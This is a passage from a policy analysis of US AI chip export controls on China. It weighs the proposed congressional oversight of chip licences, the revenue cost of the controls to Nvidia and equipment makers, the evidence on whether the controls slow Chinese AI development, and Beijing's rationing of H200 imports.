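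The election gave more power to people who want stricter chip laws, but it is poor evidence that the public asked for them. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters who dislike data centres or chatbots have also not necessarily formed a view on licences for the H200. Warren therefore read the result generously when she said in her opening statement at the Huang hearing that "The American people have spoken loudly in favor of aggressive action" on AI (Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026).

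### Whether Congress would hold the president to it

Congress has long given way to presidents on foreign sales. Since the 1970s, members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales under the procedure that the AI Overwatch Act copies, and none has stopped a sale. A president can veto such a resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Under the Act, the president could also veto a resolution to block H200 licences, and Congress would need the same majorities to override it.

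In practice, Congress influences arms sales earlier and less formally. The State Department shows proposed sales to committee leaders in confidence and usually waits if one of them objects. This arrangement works only while both sides cooperate. In February 2025, the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee objection. Khawam doubts that a similar informal system could develop for chips under an administration that opposes the policy.

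Publicity may be more useful. On November 19, 2026, Mast used Congress's existing powers under ECRA to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications for licences to export chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Advance notice would let members publish such information before the chips ship.

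Congress has had more success changing export rules than blocking individual sales. In the defence bill for fiscal 1999, it classified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department because of worries about technology transfer to China. That change is a closer precedent for the Blackwell ban than the failed arms resolutions are. Under a ban, opponents can stop a sale with a majority in only one chamber.

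Khawam sees a drawback in that strength, because a ban reflects the threat as Congress saw it when it voted and can outlast the reasons for it. He therefore makes a case for giving Congress notice and a chance to object, even for the fastest chips. Supporters of a ban answer that such a system would let a determined president sell almost anything. The 18-month term partly addresses Khawam's concern.

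Even a ban depends on the executive branch to enforce it. Trump delayed the TikTok shutdown that Congress had required by statute, and he could likewise announce that he would not punish unlicensed chip sales. Nvidia would take a serious risk by relying on that, since a later administration could prosecute. Quieter forms of leniency are more likely, such as BIS investigating smuggling slowly or delaying the rules that the Chip Security and Match Acts require.

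BIS could also certify H200 buyers on thin evidence. The AI Overwatch Act would become part of ECRA, which exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary court review, so Congress could contest a doubtful certification mainly through hearings, its control of the budget or another law. Once the lock on the thresholds ended, BIS could raise them if it found no harm to national security, consulted Congress and won a majority vote among department officials, who work for the president.

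Trump would still have other concessions to offer Beijing. The April text does not cover the affiliates rule or removals from the Entity List, and both have been part of his dealings with China or could be. He could offer Xi another suspension in January, but not Blackwell chips.

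## What the controls cost American companies

If Congress bans Blackwell sales, Nvidia will lose business that the president can no longer restore. How much that matters depends on what the chip controls cost American companies and whether those companies can sell elsewhere. The controls have clearly cost them billions of dollars in revenue. There is little evidence for critics' more serious charge, that lost sales reduce research and so weaken the lead the controls are meant to protect. For AI chips, most of the evidence currently contradicts it.

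### Nvidia's lost sales

The clearest case is Nvidia's H20 chip. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. In the quarter that ended on April 27, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the requirement and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth (NVIDIA, 2025). It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter. The lost sales for the two quarters total about $10.5 billion, roughly a tenth of what the company would otherwise have sold.

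Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had committed to buy, $1 billion less than it first announced. Adding this charge to the lost sales would count some of the damage twice, because the charge covers the cost of chips Nvidia had hoped to sell. AMD, whose MI308 chip came under a similar requirement, told investors to expect charges of up to $800 million.

These losses are easy to attribute to the controls because the rule changed on a known day and Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China. Later losses are harder to attribute. After BIS began licensing the H20 again, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, large orders never came because of geopolitical issues and stronger Chinese competition. Since BIS had licensed the H20 sales, American controls can't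 fully explain why they were so low.

Nvidia's annual accounts, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, give a longer view:

| Fiscal year, ending in January | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Total revenue | Share from China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

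Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the year after BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023. It then fell by $5.4 billion in fiscal 2026, while the company's total revenue rose by $85.4 billion. The China figures only loosely measure data-centre sales in the country, because they include Nvidia's other products and are based on where customers have their headquarters. A Chinese company's purchases for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, count as revenue from China.

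In August 2025 Nvidia warned investors that it might "effectively be foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, according to Fortune (2025). It has since come close to that, but its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 still rose 103 percent from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Licensed chips sold to China accounted for $2.4 billion, or about 2 percent, of that data-centre revenue. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of AI chips to Chinese data centres.

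Huang's estimate of a $50 billion Chinese market implies a larger loss. At the October 2026 rate, Nvidia earns about $463 billion a year, so another $50 billion would add 11 percent. But the $50 billion is a seller's estimate of the whole market, which Nvidia would have to share with Huawei even if Washington and Beijing both allowed unlimited sales.

### What happened to the suppliers of blacklisted companies

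Nvidia's accounts don't show what would have happened without the controls, and Nvidia is an unusual company. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate this for American exporters generally in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in April 2024 and in revised form in February 2025. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* called it the only prominent study at the time to quantify the domestic cost, and critics of the controls rely on it heavily.

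The economists collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List or on two related lists, one of military buyers and one of buyers it could not verify. They used a database of business relationships to find these organisations' American suppliers. They compared those suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customers on the lists. For most outcomes, they looked at the three years before and after a listing.

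The share-price analysis covers 250 cases and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after BIS listed a customer, the supplier's shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than a standard model of stock returns would predict. This was an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier, which Crosignani and colleagues multiplied by the number of suppliers to get a total of about $130 billion.

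They had company accounts for 655 exporters, 126 of which had listed customers. Relative to the comparison group, those suppliers changed as follows:

| Outcome | Change after a customer's listing |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of the suppliers' average |
| Cash flow | Down by a fifth of the suppliers' average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

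Banks also cut their term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest and lent for shorter periods, but left credit lines unchanged.

The suppliers lost money mainly because they did not replace lost customers. Over three years, they gained no significant number of new customers in the United States or allied countries. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, ending 50 to 75 percent more of these relationships than the comparison group did. The economists think the suppliers feared that such customers would be listed next or would resell to listed companies. Part of the cost therefore came from caution beyond what the rules required.

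The comparison group makes this a strong design. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 affected both sets of exporters, so the tariffs are unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups. But the study is about blacklisting individual buyers, across all industries. Its company accounts end in 2022, so they contain almost nothing about the countrywide chip controls introduced that October. The economists also left out the 17 cases, out of 156, in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This choice favours larger effects, but they report similar, though noisier, results with those cases included.

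The $130 billion figure needs the most care because it estimates the market's first reaction, and it should not be quoted as a lasting loss. In a follow-up paper on mutual funds, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that the suppliers' share prices later recovered. They offer two explanations. Funds may have pushed prices too low by selling in a hurry, in which case much of the $130 billion was never a real loss. Or investors may now demand a higher return for holding a company exposed to export controls, which would make it more expensive for that company to raise money.

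Marco Macchiavelli, who worked on both papers, used the first in his CSIS debate with Girishankar and Borman. His opponents' test was whether American companies lose business to foreign rivals. That paper gives him some support even on this test, because it found that non-American suppliers of the same Chinese companies gained revenue. It does not settle how the controls affect innovation, because it measured capital spending but not research.

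### Research spending after the controls

In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher directly measured research spending at the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of leading American and allied chip companies, on September 30, 2024. He used their earnings calls to identify companies that said they were affected by the Huawei listing of May 2019 or the October 2022 controls, and treated the rest as a comparison group. He then compared each group's research spending in the two years before and after.

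| Event | Growth in research spending, affected companies | Growth in research spending, other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| Controls of October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

After the Huawei listing, patent filings rose by 21 percent at the affected companies and 12 percent at the others. Patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing, so Schumacher could not yet make this comparison for the 2022 controls. He found no earnings call in which managers said the controls had reduced innovation.

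These numbers do not mean that export controls encourage research. The October 2022 rules covered AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies were largely those that profited most from the AI boom that began weeks later. Schumacher gives this explanation first, then adds government subsidies, strong ties with innovative customers, and market positions secure enough to protect research budgets when revenue falls. His method also can't rule out that the affected companies would have spent even more without the controls.

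He also chose companies from the index as it stood at the end of the period, so the study would miss any that had shrunk too far to be included. And managers have good reasons to sound confident to investors. The study is still useful evidence against the claim that the controls had already caused a visible drop in research at the leading companies by 2024. It offers little evidence about smaller ones, and Schumacher warned against treating it as permission to expand the controls.

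The Fed and CSIS results can both be true, because a company with lower profit and fewer staff after losing a Chinese customer can still protect its research budget, much as the suppliers in the Fed study maintained their capital spending. The samples also differ, since the Fed economists compared companies within the same industry, mostly before the AI boom, while Schumacher compared 30 large chip companies before and after it.

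### A model of complete decoupling

The largest estimate of lost research comes from a model that ITIF published in November 2025. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* starts from the Chinese chip market in 2024, which was worth $151.3 billion. American companies had 50.7 percent of it, and the American industry spent 17.7 percent of its revenue on research:

Lost sales: $151.3 billion × 50.7% = $76.7 billion

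Lost research: $76.7 billion × 17.7% = $13.6 billion

That would be 24 percent of the $56.2 billion that the industry spent on research in 2024. But the model describes a world in which American companies sell no chips of any kind to China. ITIF is clear that this is hypothetical and that actual controls are much narrower. Most of the $76.7 billion is for ordinary products, such as memory and the chips in phones and cars, which American companies may still sell to most Chinese buyers. The model has three milder versions:

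| Scenario | Loss of sales to China | Lost sales | Lost research | Lost chip industry jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | Over 80,000 |
| Considerable | 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | Over 40,000 |
| Partial | 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | About 20,000 |
| Entity List only | 10% | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | Over 8,000 |

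The Entity List scenario is the closest to present policy, but its 10 percent figure is an assumption and may be too low for AI chips. Nvidia lost $10.5 billion on the H20 in half a year, more than the scenario's $7.7 billion loss for the whole industry over a full year. The $50 billion market for data-centre chips that Huang described would equal about two-thirds of all American chip sales to China in ITIF's base year. Because the model uses 2024 sales, it misses most of the growth in AI since then.

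ITIF also projects the losses five and ten years ahead, but its baseline strangely implies that even with no new controls, American companies' share of the Chinese market would fall from 50.7 percent in 2024 to about 31 percent after five years. The 31 percent follows from ITIF's scenario with only the Entity List in place, which removes a tenth of American companies' sales and leaves them with 28.3 percent of the market after five years (28.3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 31).

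Two assumptions cause this. ITIF expects American sales to China to keep growing at their average rate for 2020 to 2024, which works out at only 1.7 percent a year, while the world market grows by about 5.5 percent. It also replaces China's actual 24 percent share of world demand in 2024 with a ten-year average, which its figures imply is about 32 percent. The Chinese market then jumps from $151 billion to about $266 billion, while American sales there rise only from $76.7 billion to $83.6 billion:

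83.6 ÷ 266 ≈ 31%

If China's share of world demand had stayed at 24 percent, its market would be about $198 billion and the American share would be 42 percent. So slow sales growth explains a little under half of the drop, and the switch to a ten-year average explains the rest.

ITIF calculates dollar losses from American sales, not market shares, so the switch does not affect its estimate that full decoupling would cost $83.6 billion in the fifth year. But the loss would be about $135 billion if the baseline assumed that American companies kept 50.7 percent of a $266 billion market. The growth rate also comes from years when Washington was already restricting sales to Huawei, SMIC and Chinese AI developers, so ITIF is measuring the cost of further decoupling from a baseline that existing controls had already lowered.

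The job figures are even rougher. ITIF divides lost revenue by the industry's average revenue per employee, about $920,000, which assumes that companies always cut staff in proportion to sales. This gives about 83,000 lost jobs under full decoupling. ITIF then multiplies that number by 5.7 to estimate job losses elsewhere in the economy. This adds almost 500,000 jobs to the total and assumes that none of those workers would find other employment.

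### When other buyers take the chips

ITIF's method treats every sale lost in China as revenue lost for good. That is reasonable for a company with spare capacity. For a company that can't make enough chips for its existing customers, the cost of a ban is roughly:

chips kept out of China × (profit per chip in China − profit per chip from the next buyer)

If there is no next buyer, the company loses the entire profit. If another customer will pay as much, it loses nothing.

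Nvidia cannot currently supply enough chips to meet demand. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, the company expected revenue to grow by about 70 percent in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. Its customers' forecasts pointed to faster growth, but it did not expect to have enough supply to meet demand until the end of that fiscal year at the earliest. It also said that H200 shipments to China were lowering its overall profit margin. The H200 uses scarce high-bandwidth memory, so a sale to China may have used up parts that would have earned more in a newer chip for an American customer.

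Cloud companies' shortage of computing power in 2025 did not offset every loss from the controls. Nvidia could not simply sell its H20s to other buyers that April, because the chip was too slow to interest cloud companies. A chipmaker is more exposed to a sudden rule change when it makes a chip for China than when it makes one with buyers everywhere.

Supply can also grow. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion by November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia might have ordered more capacity years ago if it had had a secure Chinese market. Once the shortage ends, each lost Chinese sale will again be a real loss. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* argues that a shrinking market share could "over time" leave American companies with too little revenue for the next generation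 of technology.

But a lack of revenue is not limiting Nvidia's research at present. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that in the quarter that ended in April 2026, the company spent $6.3 billion on research, 58 percent more than a year earlier, and $20.2 billion on buying back its own shares. In the October quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. If it had earned another few billion dollars in China, it would probably have returned most of that money to shareholders too.

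ITIF's 17.7 percent is also far too high for Nvidia, which spent 7.7 percent of its revenue on research in the April quarter. Its revenue was $37.6 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, and its research spending was $2.3 billion higher, or about six cents more research for each extra dollar of revenue. At that rate, losing a $50 billion market would reduce its research spending by about $3 billion a year, compared with almost $9 billion at ITIF's percentage. This estimate is rough because Nvidia bases its research budget on expected sales, not last quarter's revenue.

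A stronger version of the critics' argument is that even a company with plenty of cash may do less research if it expects to be shut out of a large market, because each new design will have fewer buyers. Demand outside China is now growing so fast that the loss of Chinese buyers can hardly be discouraging Nvidia. The loss could matter more if the AI boom fades, or for smaller companies that depend on borrowing. The Fed study found that banks tightened their lending to affected suppliers, and a company with no buyback programme to cut has to find the money somewhere else.

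### Equipment makers

American companies that make chipmaking equipment can't redirect their sales as easily. A cloud company can use almost any number of AI chips, but a chip factory buys an etching machine only when it is adding a production line or replacing an old tool. If a Chinese factory cancels an order, the toolmaker needs to find a factory in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States that is expanding. Foreign rivals can also take the Chinese order when allied governments allow it.

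Within weeks of the October 2022 controls, the American toolmakers forecast heavy revenue losses. Applied Materials told investors that the rules could reduce its revenue by up to $2.5 billion in its next fiscal year. Lam Research expected to lose between $2 billion and $2.5 billion in 2023, and KLA between $600 million and $900 million. But Applied's revenue rose slightly in fiscal 2023, from about $25.8 billion to $26.5 billion, partly because the controls largely left alone Chinese factories that make older chips, and those factories bought more machines. SemiAnalysis found that customers outside China also made up for lost Chinese business.

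This shows that a company's first estimate of its losses can be a poor guide to its later revenue, though Applied might have grown faster without the controls. Triolo's prediction that the controls will "cripple" toolmakers may also be unreliable.

The AI boom helps toolmakers too, though less directly. Nvidia's suppliers need new machines to expand factory capacity and relieve the shortages of memory and advanced chips. Schumacher noted that leading manufacturers such as TSMC remained available as customers and research partners after 2022. But his averages combine toolmakers and chip designers, so the 68 percent rise in research spending may reflect the designers more than the toolmakers.

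Toolmakers are more exposed to any widening of the controls, because some of the sales that protected them after 2022 went to Chinese factories that a broader rule could cover. When BIS published the affiliates rule in 2025, Applied Materials estimated that the rule would reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by about $600 million. The rule's suspension ends on January 10, 2027.

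## Whether the controls slow China, and whether loosening would undo its shift to domestic chips

The sales that American companies lose bring a benefit only if the controls hold China back. They probably did in 2026, when Chinese AI developers were short of computing power, paid high prices for American chips, and expected to release new models less often if they lost access to more of those chips. Loosening the controls looks unlikely to win those buyers back for long, mainly because of the Chinese government. Chinese companies still order Nvidia products by the million, but Beijing lets in only a small part of what Washington has licensed.

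### How much computing power China can make

Khawam's estimate of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026, implies domestic production worth about 450,000 H200s. By TPP, that equals about 200,000 of Nvidia's B300s:

450,000 × 15,832 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 198,000

Nvidia sells far more than China produces. AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) that sellers in China's unofficial market were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips in October 2026. At eight chips per server, that is roughly $360,000 a chip, many times what ordinary customers pay. Even if Nvidia had charged that much for every chip, its $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the October quarter would represent about 300,000 chips, 50 percent more than the B300 equivalent of China's output for the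 whole year. In a 2025 paper on China's chip deficit, the Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary partly because Chinese factories did not make all of its chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. But according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Huawei had reportedly used shell companies to trick TSMC into making 2 million chiplets. Each Ascend 910C contains two chiplets, so those 2 million could supply up to a million finished chips.

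Once the stock runs out, Huawei depends mainly on SMIC. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips in 2026. SMIC has to make these chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so each one takes more steps and more come out faulty.

High-bandwidth memory, which the December 2024 package restricted, may be an even tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that ChangXin Memory Technologies, the leading Chinese supplier, might make about 2 million stacks of this memory in 2026. An Ascend 910C uses eight:

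2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips

A 910C is also somewhat slower than an H200. Producing the equivalent of 450,000 H200s would therefore require faster progress at ChangXin, or memory that Chinese companies had stockpiled or smuggled.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers also use chips that the controls were meant to block. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been as fast as an H200, they would have equalled almost a third of China's expected domestic output for 2026. Smuggling on that scale is a serious gap in the controls, but it still leaves China far behind.

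Individual cases show that Chinese developers can get current chips, but not how many they get. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, signed a contract to rent 32 Nvidia B300 servers inside China, according to documents described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Prices suggest that these routes have not met demand. At the end of October 2026, a seller was offering an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. AI use was growing fast and Beijing was holding back H200s that Washington had licensed, so American controls do not explain the whole rise. But buyers would be unlikely to pay triple for an older chip if they could easily get Blackwells.

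### What Chinese developers expect to lose

The most specific evidence on whether the controls slow China concerns Moonshot. The company usually leaves about six months between major models. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story that The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

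In July 2026, Moonshot was looking for more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a model much larger than its recent Kimi K3, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. After BIS announced the remote-access rule in November, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

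The Business Times gives a market price of $7.19 an hour for renting a B300 after the rule came out. At that price, the deal would have paid for about 2,400 B300s running without a break for a year:

$150,000,000 ÷ ($7.19 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 2,400

Moonshot may have negotiated a lower price and so got more chips. Either way, the deal was probably at least ten times the new rule's limit of about 222 B300s.

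Moonshot's expectation is only a forecast, and it assumes a complete loss of access, but BIS could license some rentals and the company could find more chips inside China. The forecast is still more informative than most comparisons between the two countries because it compares the same developer with and without one input.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. One of The Business Times' sources said the new computing restrictions could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

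Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may lag competitors by up to nine months, and blamed both chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. The two causes are hard to separate because a developer that can no longer train on another model's answers needs more computing power to reach the same result.

In April 2026, after a classified briefing from the CIA and other agencies, the Republican chairmen of two House committees said that the controls "have strengthened America's advantage". Their statement, the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), also calls for tighter controls. Outsiders cannot check the chairmen's interpretation of the evidence because it is classified.

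### Why good Chinese models do not settle the question

Moonshot's Kimi K3 unsettled Silicon Valley when it was released in July 2026, much as DeepSeek's R1 had in January 2025, and critics of the controls can cite both as signs of failure. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek trained R1 and its predecessor, V3, on Nvidia's H800s. BIS did not restrict that chip until October 2023. R1 is therefore evidence that the first thresholds were too loose, but it cannot show what DeepSeek would have achieved without American chips.

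K3 may be a case of poor enforcement. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, another Blackwell product, and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. If Kratsios is right, K3's quality is weak evidence of what China can do with the chips the controls allow.

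Distillation saves computing power because the developer of the stronger model has already done much of the trial and error. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of distillation. An American official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation weakens the controls because it lets a developer get a better model from the same chips, but the developer still needs chips to run that model for millions of users.

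Chinese developers have also become more efficient through their own work. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model, and said its new design let it match models three or four times as large. Jin and colleagues found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers focused relatively more on saving computing power, such as by compressing models and reducing the computation needed to run them.

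They also counted forks, the copies of a software project that programmers make to build on it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 for each Chinese language-model project and by 0.012 for each American one. The difference was largest around export controls on advanced chips. This correlation may have other causes, especially the worldwide rush into language models at the time, but it fits the critics' claim that the controls pushed Chinese programmers toward open models they could run and modify themselves.

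American developers can also adopt published methods for using computing power more efficiently, so greater efficiency does not cancel the American advantage in chips. It helps China catch up only where more computing power no longer makes much difference, or where Chinese developers keep their methods secret.

A Chinese lag is equally weak evidence that the controls work. Chinese developers might trail American ones even with the same chips, because they have less money or started later. In 2026, the defences against distillation and their own government's refusal to let in more H200s were also slowing them.

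### Whether the effect will last

China's memory and equipment industries are improving, which could weaken the controls over time. CSIS reports that ChangXin helped raise China's share of the world memory market from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years. Huawei's Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from Chinese suppliers and 5 from elsewhere. These figures date from about spring 2025, and neither is about AI chips. Ordinary memory is easier to make than high-bandwidth memory, and phones need far less computing power than data centres.

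The same paper cites a Peking University transistor that its developers said could run 40 percent faster than TSMC's 3-nanometre devices while using 10 percent less energy. But a laboratory can make a few excellent transistors years before any factory can put billions of them on a chip at an acceptable price. Equipment is a better guide to how soon China could catch up. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

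CSIS concludes that the controls are "at best a short-term palliative". That may prove correct for the 2030s, but the gap could still widen until then, as the Council on Foreign Relations projected for 2027. A gap that widens until the 2030s would be enough to support Amodei's case for the controls.

### How China responded when Washington allowed sales

Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 almost as soon as they became possible again. At the end of July 2025, as Nvidia prepared to resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and hardly any sales followed.

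The H200 is a much better chip, and Chinese companies wanted it more. Their government still let in very few:

| Stage | Number of chips |
| --- | --- |
| American approvals over six months, for Nvidia and AMD chips | Nearly 900,000 |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200 purchases that Beijing might approve in total, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
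| H200s that large internet companies had obtained by November 2026 | About 10,000 each for several companies |

The approvals figure comes from Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in mid-July, even as Washington licensed more buyers (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Beijing was issuing import licences case by case, so Nvidia needed permission from both governments. Washington reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import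 licenses*, 2026). Most of them were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the company's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the October quarter covered all of them, each chip would have sold for $4,000, well below the list price of Nvidia's weaker workstation cards. Either Nvidia had not yet counted much of the stock as sold, or Reuters' two sources gave too high a number.

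In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. For inference, or running finished models, the officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips. This division makes sense for Beijing because Chinese chips are furthest behind in training, and inference gives Huawei and its rivals a large market in which to improve.

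The companies' orders for the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card slow enough to comply with the American controls, show their preferences more clearly. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million, twice the most that Nvidia could supply worldwide in 2027. Kwon (2026) reported in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that Nvidia told some customers to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they had ordered.

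Companies that expect a shortage often order more than they need, so real demand may be well below 6 million cards. Still, a year earlier Chinese buyers shunned the RTX 6000D, a card of similar performance, because they thought it too expensive, and its price in China has since doubled. Most of the new cards are for inference, the work Beijing had wanted Chinese chips to do. This demand is hard to explain if Chinese chips are already good enough and plentiful. Nvidia attributes the rush to "outdated" export controls (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*).

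### What the controls added to an older policy

Girishankar and Borman argue that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. "Made in China 2025" dates from 2015, and Jin and colleagues point out that the five-year plans that began in 2016 and 2021 both made technological self-reliance a national priority. The controls cannot have caused those plans, and repealing the controls would not end China's policy of self-reliance.

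The controls did change how China pursued self-sufficiency in chips. According to CSIS, Beijing had put most of its money into manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would remain available, and it now spends heavily on chip research as well. The effect on companies was probably greater. Before 2019, Huawei could buy the best American components and had little commercial reason to replace them. After the Entity List restricted its access to them, it designed its own or found Chinese suppliers. Developers such as ByteDance have less reason to favour domestic chips permanently, since they do not sell chips.

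After a rollback, internet companies would buy more from Nvidia if Beijing let them. Huawei, which now competes with Nvidia, would keep selling its own chips. Beijing would probably continue to ration imports as long as Washington could cut off the supply again.

### What a rollback would win back and give away

If Nvidia filled 5 to 10 percent of all Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500, it would sell 300,000 to 600,000 cards at about $11,400 each, for $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion in revenue. The cards already comply with the controls, so these sales do not need a rollback. Even with another $9.6 billion a year from licensed Hopper chips, which Nvidia has stopped shipping, the total would be at most a third of the $50 billion market that Huang described. A wider American licence would add little unless Beijing approved more imports.

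The capability that H200 sales transfer depends on the same decision. Domestic output worth 450,000 H200s in 2026 provides a rough scale:

| H200s that reach the mainland | Addition to a year's domestic output |
| --- | --- |
| 50,000 (10,000 each for five companies) | 11% |
| 200,000 | 44% |
| 600,000 | 133% |
| 900,000 | 200% |

At the top of this range, American sales would triple the computing power that China gained that year. The same number of B300s would transfer about 2.3 times as much computing power. At the bottom of the range, sales matter much less, though these percentages understate their value for training, where Chinese chips cannot yet match the H200.

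Compliant cards can still provide substantial computing power in large numbers. A card with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence, so 600,000 RTX PRO 5500s would have at most the combined TPP of about 182,000 H200s (600,000 × 4,800 ÷ 15,832). They would probably be less useful than that suggests, since training a large model on many slow cards requires them to exchange data constantly. This matters less for inference, which splits more easily among separate machines.

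Beijing's current policy makes selling more chips to China a bad deal for the United States. Beijing admits American chips for training, where they add most to Chinese capability, but tries to reserve the inference market, which Huang hopes to win, for domestic suppliers. If Beijing kept to that policy, selling more H200s would speed up Chinese model development without slowing Huawei much. The case for a rollback would be stronger if Beijing opened inference to American chips on a large scale, because the sales would then take revenue from Huawei, although they would still give China a great deal of computing power.

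If Washington loosened the equipment controls, American toolmakers could probably regain sales faster than Nvidia could, because Chinese chip factories kept buying the American tools they were allowed to buy after 2022. But SMIC and ChangXin could use better tools to make more of the AI chips and memory that China lacks, for as long as they could keep the machines running. While an H200 loses much of its value in a few years as faster chips replace it, a factory that has learned to make a better chip keeps that knowledge even if Washington restores the controls.

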